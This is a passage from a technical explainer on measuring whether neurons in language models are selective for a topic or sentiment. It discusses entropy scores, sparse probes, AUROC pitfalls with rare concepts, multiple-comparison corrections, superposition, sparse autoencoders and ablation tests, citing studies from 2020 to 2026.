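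Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *SEDATE*, adapted the score to two sets of texts, one aggressive and one not. With two sets, the entropy runs from 0 to log 2, about 0.693. A low value does not show which set a neuron prefers, so they kept only neurons that fire more on the aggressive texts. Their rule has no minimum firing rate, so it can select neurons that almost never fire. As written, their formula also divides the number of firings by the number of documents instead of the number of tokens. If the aggressive documents were twice as long as the others, a neuron that fired on one token in ten in both sets would appear to prefer the aggressive texts by two to one.

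This score can miss obvious selectivity because it ignores how strongly a neuron fires. The neuron in the example is above zero on all four favourable reviews and three of the four unfavourable ones, so its entropy is 0.683, almost the maximum. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) replaces the zero threshold with a high percentile of the activations, which would help here. It also notes that the entropy depends on which languages are compared, and the same would hold for topics. A neuron that fires on all sport would look highly specific in a set with one sports topic, but much less so in a set with football, tennis and hockey.

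Ignoring activation strength can also be an advantage. When Tang and colleagues calculated the entropy from mean activations instead of firing rates, the neurons they found were less specific to one language. Switching off the neurons identified as Indonesian, for example, also made the model worse at Spanish.

### A probe with one neuron

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the label from activations. With one neuron it amounts to a threshold: above it the probe predicts "favourable", and below it "unfavourable". (If the neuron's activation falls on praise, the probe predicts the other way round.) The usual scores come from counting its correct and incorrect predictions:

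precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of texts above the threshold that are favourable, and recall is the share of favourable texts that are above the threshold. F1 is high only if both are high. In the example, a threshold of 1 gives precision, recall and F1 of 0.75 each. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 includes all four favourable reviews but also two unfavourable ones, so precision falls to 0.67, recall rises to 1 and F1 rises to 0.80. Raising it to 2.2 gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5.

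Comparing a neuron's precision and recall can suggest how its concept differs from the label. A neuron for sport, tested on the label "football", will have high recall and low precision, because it fires on football but also on tennis. A neuron for goalkeepers will have high precision and low recall. Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns when they looked for grammatical neurons in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One neuron fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. Another, found while looking for verbs in general, fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

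Low precision can also mean that the neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that responds to both football and tax law has the same high recall and low precision on "football" as a neuron that responds to sport in general. Distinguishing the two requires reading the false positives. It is worth trying several thresholds first, since low recall may only mean that the threshold was too high.

### Rare topics

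Precision depends on how common the topic is in the test set. Suppose a neuron fires on 90 per cent of the tokens in text about cricket and on 1 per cent of all other tokens. If half the tokens in the test set come from cricket reports, its precision is 99 per cent. Now suppose that cricket makes up only 0.1 per cent of a real corpus. In a million tokens, the neuron fires on 900 of the 1,000 about cricket and on 9,990 of the other 999,000, so its precision is 900/10,890, or about 8 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision in this corpus, it would have to fire on no more than about one in 10,000 of the other tokens.

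Averaging a neuron's activation over each passage may reduce the effect of token-level false alarms. If the false alarms are scattered, a cricket neuron fires on about one token in a 100-token passage about something else and about 90 in a 100-token passage about cricket, so the passages are easy to separate. If the false alarms are concentrated in passages about baseball, averaging will not remove them.

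AUROC does not depend on how common the topic is, so scores are easy to compare across test sets, but a neuron can score close to 1 even when much of the text it fires on is about something else. Suppose football makes up 0.1 per cent of a corpus and all sport, including football, makes up 0.2 per cent. A neuron that fires on all sport and nothing else has a precision of 50 per cent for football, but its AUROC is 0.9995 because other sports make up only about 0.1 per cent of the negatives.

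Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for weaknesses of this kind by altering the labels in two tests. The first deleted half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow for the neuron. The second doubled the number of positive labels by adding random texts, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

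F1 passed, as did the correlation between activations and labels, which is 0.56 for the reviews. The mean difference and AUROC both failed the test with missing labels. On real neurons, the mean difference fell noticeably in only 60 per cent of cases and AUROC in only 53 per cent. Average precision fell in at least 95 per cent of cases in both tests on real neurons. It narrowly missed the pass mark in a simulation, where it failed only on perfectly balanced data. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. In a separate comparison on neurons whose concept they already knew, correlation matched neurons with their concepts better than the other scores did. (They treat the label as predicting the neuron, so they call AUROC and average precision, as defined here, "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC", and their "recall" is precision here.)

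AUROC and the mean difference are reasonable for a first pass over a balanced set, but showing that a neuron is specific to one topic requires measuring its precision on text where that topic appears at a realistic frequency.

### Probes with several neurons

If a layer spreads praise over three neurons, each of them may score poorly alone. A k-sparse probe looks for small groups by allowing the classifier to use at most k neurons. The difficulty is choosing them, since a layer of 12,288 neurons contains about 309 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues proceeded in steps:

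1. Calculate the mean difference for every neuron in a layer and keep the 1,024 with the largest.
2. Select k of these, for example the k with the largest mean difference or mutual information.
3. Train a new classifier (logistic regression) on those k neurons alone, weighting the two classes equally if one is rarer.
4. Measure F1 on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Repeat for each layer and for different values of k.

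They compared several selection methods on more than 100 properties and seven models. One ranks neurons by their weights in a larger probe, trained with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero (L1). Another, optimal sparse probing, uses an exact search to find the best possible set of k neurons. The table gives the average F1 in the best layer.

| How the neurons were selected | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Seconds per search |
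|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |

For a single neuron, the score that takes the least compute did as well as any other. The more elaborate methods gained a point or two at larger k, probably because they can avoid picking several neurons that carry the same information. A probe on eight randomly chosen neurons (first row) reached an F1 of 0.755, so an F1 of 0.8 from an eight-neuron probe would be weak evidence that those particular neurons are special.

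Superposition is one possible reason that a probe does badly with one neuron and well with several. Another is that the layer has no neuron for the whole category, such as athletes, only separate ones for footballers, baseball players and so on. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together. If only one fires for each athlete, the category is a union of narrower ones. A sparse probe also tends to leave out neurons that duplicate one it already includes. To find all the relevant neurons, a researcher can remove those found so far and run the search again.

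### When a good probe uses a poor ranking

Many earlier studies ranked neurons with a probe and then used the same probe's accuracy as evidence that the ranking was good. Antverg and Belinkov argued that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since accuracy depends on both. For example, a strong classifier can do well even with badly chosen neurons.

To separate the two, they tested each of two classifiers with each of seven rankings: three from different selection methods, the same three in reverse, and one random. They used multilingual BERT and a similar model, with 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer for each. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of each word's vector, not MLP neurons, and the attributes were ones such as tense and gender, not topics.

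In almost half of the combinations, the best-first rankings beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, at least for larger sets of neurons, one classifier did better with random neurons, or even with those ranked worst, than the other did with the neurons it ranked best. For small sets, the linear classifier was more accurate with the other classifier's ranking than with its own.

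Part of the explanation was that the classifier that assumes each coordinate follows a bell curve tended to memorise which label went with which word. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they give every word an arbitrary label and train the probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, it is probably memorising. The literature calls the gap between the two accuracies "selectivity", but this is a property of the probe and is unrelated to how selective a neuron is.

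Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked coordinates by probe weights, the kind of method Antverg and Belinkov criticised, but they also included useful controls. They kept 20 per cent of BERT's coordinates and set the rest to zero in the probe. For parts of speech, accuracy was 90 per cent with the top-ranked coordinates, 28 per cent with random ones and 17 per cent with the lowest-ranked. For a harder task about sentence structure, the figures were 75, 71 and 59 per cent. On that task the top-ranked coordinates did only slightly better than random ones, which a comparison with the lowest-ranked coordinates alone would not have shown.

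Gurnee and colleagues answer the criticism with optimal sparse probing. If a method provably finds the best set of k neurons, a poor result cannot be due to a poor ranking. But the exact search considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, so it could miss a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. It also often reached its one-minute limit before proving that its answer was the best.

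The criticism is weaker for single neurons. A threshold on one activation can memorise almost nothing, and a computer can test every neuron, so there is no need to rank them first. With larger k, a sound comparison changes only the neurons, not the classifier, and includes a random set of neurons.

Another way to judge a ranking is to check whether other methods choose the same neurons, as *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) does. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods work differently. Antverg and Belinkov found the most overlap between the linear probe and the mean difference, which both look for neurons that separate the classes. They also found that the mean difference was the best at picking coordinates that affected the model's output, though it was usually the weakest of the three rankings when tested with probes.

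### The best of 442,368 neurons

A search over a whole model will find high scores even if there is nothing to find. Imagine that none of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B has anything to do with sentiment, that they vary independently, and that a researcher calculates AUROC for each on 200 favourable and 200 unfavourable texts. Each score should be 0.5, give or take some chance variation. The standard deviation of that variation is

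√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 × n₊ × n₋)) = √(401 / 480,000) ≈ 0.029

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. The largest of 442,368 independent draws from a bell curve is expected to be about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. The best neuron would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 4.7 × 0.029, or 0.64. With only 20 texts per class it would be around 0.9, which looks like an excellent sentiment neuron. With 2,000 per class it would be about 0.54. Real neurons are correlated, which usually makes the effect somewhat smaller.

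*Psychological Concept Neurons* illustrates the risk. Its questionnaire has 60 statements, 12 for each trait, and one analysis used the 1,000 highest-scoring units for each trait from a model with more than 450,000. If none of the model's units were selective, the best would still have an AUROC of about 0.9 by chance on 12 positives and 48 negatives, and the thousandth would be near 0.76. A top-1,000 cutoff selects 1,000 units even if none is selective, so the evidence for these units has to come from elsewhere, such as the study's interventions on them.

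*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper ran a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. It measured the correlation between sentiment and various directions in each layer, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Several correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.05).

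At a significance level of 0.05, about 22,000 of 442,368 unselective neurons would pass. The strictest correction, Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of neurons. With 200 texts per class, a neuron would then need an AUROC of about 0.65 or more (or 0.35 or less). The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the neurons that pass, which makes sense when the aim is to list candidates for further study.

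Testing on held-out text is an even simpler safeguard. The researcher picks the best neurons on one half of the texts and reports their scores on the other half. A neuron that scored 0.64 by chance on the first half will score about 0.5 on the second. The first-half score will be too high even for a truly selective neuron, because the top scorer in a large search has usually benefited from chance.

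Shuffling the labels shows how high the best score can get by chance with these neurons and texts. The researcher assigns the labels to the texts at random, reruns the entire search, records the best score, and repeats this many times. If the real labels give a best score of 0.72 and none of 1,000 shuffles exceeds 0.63, chance is not a plausible explanation. This method accounts for correlations between neurons, which the formula above ignores. With matched pairs like those of Du and colleagues, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. Shuffling cannot detect a confound, such as the link between refunds and complaints in product reviews.

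A score can also exceed chance for reasons unrelated to training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy from a version of BERT with random weights. Random weights still give "wonderful" and "awful" different vectors, and a classifier can learn which vectors go with positive or negative reviews. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. If the best neuron in the trained model scores no higher than the best one in the random model, its score may reflect only the words in the input.

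Researchers can test whether a neuron is special, as opposed to the layer it belongs to, by comparing it with random directions. They multiply the layer's activations by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of many neurons, and search those coordinates in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues used this test to show that single neurons detected compound words better than random mixtures did. They took the 100 with the largest mean difference from the neurons and from each of five sets of mixtures, then compared the 50 best F1 scores. If mixtures separated praise from complaints as well as neurons did, the layer would still carry information about sentiment, but there would be no reason to call any one of its neurons a sentiment neuron.

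## Checking whether the neuron responds to anything else

A neuron can do well on all these scores and still fire mostly on text outside its label, as the paper-title neuron did despite its F1 above 0.95. When Gurnee and colleagues plotted its activations on title tokens and on other tokens as separate distributions, they looked clearly different. Only a plot of raw counts showed that the neuron fired on more non-title tokens than title tokens.

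The exceptions were section headings, so the neuron probably responds to titles and headings in general, and the original label was too narrow. If the exceptions had been recipes and Bible verses, the neuron would have been polysemantic, but the F1 score could have been just as high, so telling the two cases apart requires reading the exceptions.

### Sorting the activations

To measure how much of a neuron's activity a label explains, a researcher can run the model on a broad corpus, divide the neuron's activations into bands from weakest to strongest, and draw a random sample of tokens from each band. Someone who doesn't know which band a token came from then reads the passage and notes what seems to have caused the activation. Suppose a neuron that scored well on "football" fires on 100,000 tokens, and the sorted samples give these invented figures:

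| Activation | Number of tokens | Average activation | Share about football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 1,000 | 7 | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 9,000 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 to 3 | 30,000 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 0 to 1 | 60,000 | 0.3 | 5% |

Football accounts for 96 per cent of the neuron's strongest activations, which are the only ones a list of top passages would show, but only 23 per cent of all its activations. Weighting each token by its activation raises the share to 51 per cent. The unweighted share is the relevant one for the claim that the neuron fires only on football, but the weighted share is more relevant to what the neuron does in the model, because the vector it adds to the residual stream is proportional to its activation.

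If the neuron fires in an article about a football club's debts, the cause could be football or finance. Rewriting the article to be about a hospital's debts and running the model again would help to separate the two. A neuron can also respond to earlier text that makes a particular next word likely. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated triggers. On inspection, it was often active where the next word was "boat". The tool that sorted the activations had missed this pattern because it used only the earlier text.

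The researcher should write down the label before sorting, because a label chosen afterwards can usually be broadened to cover the exceptions. A label as broad as "things people talk about" would fit nearly everything. If the exceptions suggest a better label, as the section headings did, the researcher should test it on a new sample.

Even if all 300 tokens in a sample are about football, the neuron may also have rare triggers that the sample missed. If 1 per cent of the neuron's activations had some other cause, a sample of 300 would still contain no exceptions about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For a neuron that fires on 100,000 tokens, that 1 per cent is 1,000 tokens, which could all concern a single unrelated subject. A larger sample is less likely to miss such a trigger, but it can't rule out rarer ones.

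### Evidence that neurons are mixed

The most direct evidence for superposition in MLP neurons comes from compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together than apart. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to each of 21 compound words, and found some for every one in three of the early layers of Pythia 1B, a one-billion-parameter model.

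The summed activations of three neurons in the same layer identify the phrase "social security". Each neuron sometimes fired more strongly on unrelated phrases than on "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron could isolate the phrase.

The sum of several neurons can detect a phrase even if each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrases, provided those other triggers are different and unrelated. For example, suppose three neurons each have an activation of 2 on "social security", and on any other phrase at most one of them is active, with an activation of up to 4. The sum is then 6 on "social security" and at most 4 on anything else, so a later layer could detect the phrase with a threshold of 5.

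Phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one two-word sequence can end at any given token. "Social security" and "prime factors" may share a neuron, but they never occur at the same token. Topics and sentiments can overlap, since a single passage can be about both football and money and also be angry. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that properties of whole passages, such as being in French, might get their own neurons because they can occur alongside other properties and because mistakes about them would seriously harm the model's predictions. The compound words are therefore strong evidence that phrases share neurons, but weak evidence that topics do.

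The team also found an indirect sign of superposition in the weights. A neuron that represents features in superposition should have large input weights and a large negative bias, so that it ignores partial matches. In the models they studied, this pattern was much stronger in the early layers than in the rest.

A concept that needs several neurons is not always in superposition. A model might identify living female footballers with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, each with a single meaning. The "social security" neurons have unrelated triggers, which rules out this explanation for them.

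A neuron can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent only two concepts, with strengths a and b. If one neuron outputs a + b and the other outputs a − b, both neurons respond to both concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this kind of rotated representation as one of three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The other two involve concepts that are not represented as directions, and representations built by combining parts rather than from separate features.

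Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this kind of compression, called superposition, occurs in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the compression saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more. In Qwen3-8B, for example, 442,368 neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 coordinates. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. The compound-word neurons look like an exception to this argument, at least in the early layers of a small model.

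Early attempts to interpret whole sets of neurons produced little evidence that they had clear meanings. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described using a sparse autoencoder to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements. A rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons gave the features much higher scores for interpretability. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL the same year, which Cammarata started, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

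These figures depend on the language model that describes the neurons as well as on the neurons themselves. A neuron with a single meaning still counts as uninterpretable if the model describes it poorly, or if ten or twenty passages are not enough to reveal the meaning.

### Different topics at different strengths

A neuron may respond to several topics, but at a different strength for each. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this on news stories in four categories (world, sport, business, and science and technology), encyclopedia articles, film reviews and texts labelled by emotion. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP layer.

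They first listed the 30 per cent of coordinates with the highest activations for each category. In GPT-2, the lists for favourable and unfavourable film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent, which they took as a sign of polysemanticity. Two random lists would overlap by only about 30 per cent. But the lists rank coordinates by how large their activations are, not by how much their activations differ between categories. A coordinate with large activations on all text therefore appears on both lists, even if it represents neither sentiment.

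Within each category, a coordinate's activations roughly followed a bell curve, and the highest-ranked coordinates often had different averages for different categories. One coordinate in Llama-3.2-3B was associated mainly with science and technology. Articles about microprocessors produced activations near its average for that category. Stories with higher activations also had a business side, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi, while those with lower activations were closer to sport and world news, such as items about marathon running and overseas ballots.

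Haider and colleagues therefore gave each category its own range on each coordinate:

range = mean ± 2.5 × standard deviation

They then compared two ways of making the model fail on one category. The first method zeroed the chosen coordinates on every text, and the second zeroed a coordinate only when its value fell inside the category's range. For news topics in GPT-2, both reduced accuracy on the chosen topic by more than 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by about 16 points with the first method and 6 with the second. In Llama, accuracy on the chosen topic fell by about 93 points with either method, but accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with the first and 48 with the second.

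The ranges help, but they do not cleanly separate the topics. If two topics have equal standard deviations, ranges of this width overlap unless the means are at least five standard deviations apart. If the means are one standard deviation apart, about 93 per cent of the other topic's activations still fall inside the range. A 48-point loss on the other topics is about what one would expect from ranges that overlap a lot.

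The bell curves may not carry over to MLP neurons either. A residual-stream coordinate is the sum of contributions from many neurons and attention heads, and such sums often follow a bell curve. The activations of an MLP neuron with ReLU typically form a spike at zero and a tail. Anyone who sorts a neuron's activations should still check whether the exceptions are spread across the whole range or concentrated in one part of it. If a neuron fires at about 7 on football and at about 2 on tax law, a threshold of 5 would give a usable football detector.

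### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

If single neurons respond to several concepts, the units of a sparse autoencoder should separate those concepts better. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026). They used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and autoencoders trained on it with about 16,000 and 65,000 units.

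Their separability score compares the distributions of a unit's activations on k different concepts:

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when all the distributions are the same and log₂ k when none of them overlap, so the score runs from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of texts per concept, JSD is the mutual information between the activation and the label, so the square of the score is the share of the uncertainty about the label that knowing the activation removes. For example, if a neuron is active on 90 per cent of football texts and 10 per cent of an equal number of other texts, recording only whether it is active gives a score of 0.73 and removes 53 per cent of the uncertainty.

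The average scores were:

| Labels | Gemma's own coordinates | Autoencoder, 16,000 units | Autoencoder, 65,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

A coordinate with a score of 0.366 removes about 13 per cent of the uncertainty about the news topic, and an autoencoder unit with a score of 0.709 removes about half. For emotions, the reduction in uncertainty rose only from about 10 to 20 per cent. The second model was a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. There, the autoencoder raised the score for emotions from 0.291 to 0.643, so emotions are not always harder to separate than topics.

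Better separation also made it easier to target a single topic. In one experiment, Fereidouni and colleagues damped each activation according to how typical it was of one news topic. With Gemma's coordinates, accuracy fell by an average of 36 points on that topic and only 1 point on the others. With the larger autoencoder, it fell by 62 points on that topic and 2 on the others.

However, some autoencoder units were still mixed. When the team listed the 80 most active units for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, about 18 per cent of the units on the smaller autoencoder's lists appeared on all four, compared with about 38 per cent for Gemma's coordinates.

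The score also favours units that are rarely active. A unit gets the maximum score of 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a unit that fired on only one text would score 1. A unit can also score 1 while responding to several concepts. For example, a unit with activations near 2 on sport, 4 on business, 6 on science and 8 on world news would separate the four topics perfectly.

Gemma's coordinates again come from the residual stream, where there is less reason to expect each one to have a single meaning than in an MLP layer. The study therefore does not show how MLP neurons would compare. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders when used to trace how a model computes an answer.

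### Counting the jobs of a neuron

By late 2026, several researchers were arguing that MLP neurons in newer models are much easier to interpret than the 2023 results suggested. They studied neurons in general and did not specifically measure selectivity for topics or sentiment.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls the overall argument a working hypothesis.

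The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. If a gated neuron is positive on football and negative on tax law, each pole responds to only one subject, even though the neuron as a whole responds to two unrelated subjects.

Responding mainly to one subject is a weaker requirement than responding only to that subject. The football neuron in the table above would probably meet the weaker one, because its strongest activations are almost all about football. Whether it should count depends partly on what its weak activations are about. Cammarata mentions a Donald Trump neuron that activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. In cases like these, the weak activations broaden the concept without adding an unrelated one. If the football neuron activated weakly on rugby and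 stadium concerts, its label would need only a small change, but weak activations on unrelated subjects would be a more serious problem.

The result also depends on the cutoff for a "strong" activation. In the football example, football accounts for 96 per cent of the top 1 per cent of activations, but only 82 per cent of the top 10 per cent. Cammarata notes that the cutoff could instead be a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation, and doubts that one rule suits every neuron. Among strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

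Deciding whether a neuron detects one thing or several is harder. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" later in training, and eventually also "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. He thinks much apparent polysemanticity comes from this kind of growth, in which each new trigger is related to an earlier one. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. A sentiment neuron could develop in the same way, responding first to "best", then also to praise, and then also to polite letter endings such as "best wishes". Each step would make sense, but the neuron would be a poor detector of favourable reviews.

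The opposite mistake is to split one concept into several. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a word can be in capitals because it is an abbreviation, because it names a constant in a program, or because someone is shouting online. A neuron that fires on all three could simply be responding to capital letters, even though a reader sorting its passages by meaning would find three groups.

### Grouping activations by how the model produces them

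In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by grouping a neuron's activations by their role in the model's computation. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and how it affected later neurons. They then clustered similar cases into "modes" and treated the similarity of the texts as a secondary question. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their effects.

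One mode can cover more than one topic. The model might produce a neuron's activations on football and on chess in much the same way, perhaps because both involve opponents and scores. The two would then belong to one mode, but it would still be wrong to call the neuron a football neuron. A random sample may also miss a rare mode. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

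The team also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage when the alternatives were random text. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In another test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers substituted these estimates for the real activations. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

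A description can be 95 per cent accurate and still miss a substantial second trigger. Suppose 90 per cent of the passages that activate a neuron are about football and 10 per cent are about tax law, but its description mentions only football. If half the test passages activate the neuron and half are random, the description will be right about 90 per cent of the first half and nearly all of the second, or about 95 per cent overall. Random text is also an easy comparison, since the vaguer description "sport" would do almost as well for a football neuron. Finding the tax-law activations requires sorting the activating passages by topic.

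All these results are from open models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders do not know whether such results carry over to companies' models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to do so.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

So far, "responding to anything else" has meant firing on other text. A neuron's meanings can also be counted by its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", because the text controls only how much of the output vector w_out the neuron adds.

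In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a question about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

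This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its input, because password cracking and the Bible have little in common, but its output has one meaning, the name "John". Sorting its activations by topic would never have suggested that label, and an automatic description based on the texts that activate it does not mention John either. A search for neurons about religion might find it, since it would presumably fire on much text about the Gospels, but a researcher who raised its activation to get religious text might just get the name.

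The 1 per cent figure covers only concepts added at the same time. It does not measure how many neurons fire on unrelated texts, as the John neuron does. A neuron adds w_out when its activation is positive and −w_out when it is negative, so it could add different concepts on different texts without being counted in the 1 per cent.

Which test to use depends on the purpose. Monitoring a model for angry text requires a neuron that fires on anger and little else, regardless of what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For steering a model toward angrier text, what the neuron adds matters more. A neuron that fires only on anger may add a vector for something that often follows anger, such as an apology, so raising its activation might make the model apologize.

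### How many neurons a token needs

Leaving weak activations out of the check would matter less if they had little effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues argue that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

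Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer is divided into groups of neurons called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One further expert, the shared expert, is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the test left the shared expert untouched. When its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. When all the active neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error.

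The router can also make neurons look more specific than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons inside an expert activated most strongly on only a few different tokens, but this held only among the tokens that the router sent to that expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. A sport neuron could similarly look like a football neuron if the router sent it football text and little other sport. Sampling only the tokens that reach an expert is enough to describe what its neurons do in the model, but it doesn't show that the neurons themselves distinguish football from other subjects. The Goodfire model's router depends much less on the token's identity, and nobody has run this check on that model yet.

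The same study measured 23 open models and found the smallest share of neurons that each had to keep on every token for its error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high. The number also rose in the other three families of models without experts:

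| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts are consistent with Cammarata's estimate, because a model could need 286,000 neurons on a token even if each responded to only one thing. But the counts limit what those things can be. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5 per cent of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is needed on about one token in five. A neuron that fired only on football could not be needed that often in ordinary text. There may still be many such neurons, but most of the activations the model needs must come from neurons that respond either to something very common,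 such as a feature of grammar, or to several things.

They also make it riskier to check only a neuron's strongest activations. A sample from the top 1 per cent would cover at most a twentieth of the tokens on which the average neuron in that model is needed. inneratom-ai plans to label neurons next, to test the 90 per cent figure directly.

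## Testing whether the model uses the neuron

A neuron that fires only on football reports may have no effect on how the model continues them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine what the neuron adds to the residual stream and how the model's predictions change when they remove or increase that contribution.

### Idle and redundant neurons

For a small change in one activation,

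change in output ≈ change in activation × gradient

The gradient is how much the output changes per unit of activation. The output might be a token's logit, the score a model computes for each token before converting the scores into probabilities. A football neuron's activation may rise sharply, from 0 on recipes to 8 on match reports. But if later layers don't use the vector the neuron adds, the gradient is close to zero, so the neuron has almost no effect on the output even though it carries information about football.

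A redundant neuron affects the output, but other neurons affect it in the same way. Suppose the next word after "The film was" must be either "great" or "terrible", and two praise neurons each add 4 to the logit of "great". If nothing else favours either word, the probability of "great" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 99.97 per cent. Ablating one neuron reduces it to 98.2 per cent, and ablating both reduces it to 50 per cent. Someone who ablated only one might conclude from the small drop that the neuron hardly mattered.

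Redundancy seems to be common. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, Suau and colleagues counted the units that detected each word sense with an average precision of at least 0.95, and the median was seven units per sense. The model may not use all seven, since average precision doesn't measure whether the model uses a unit. Shone and Dunlap intervened on neurons directly and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

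### Reading the output vector

The quickest test requires no text. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final residual stream, after rescaling, with a fixed vector u for that token. The same dot product can be taken with a neuron's output vector:

score of a token = w_out · u

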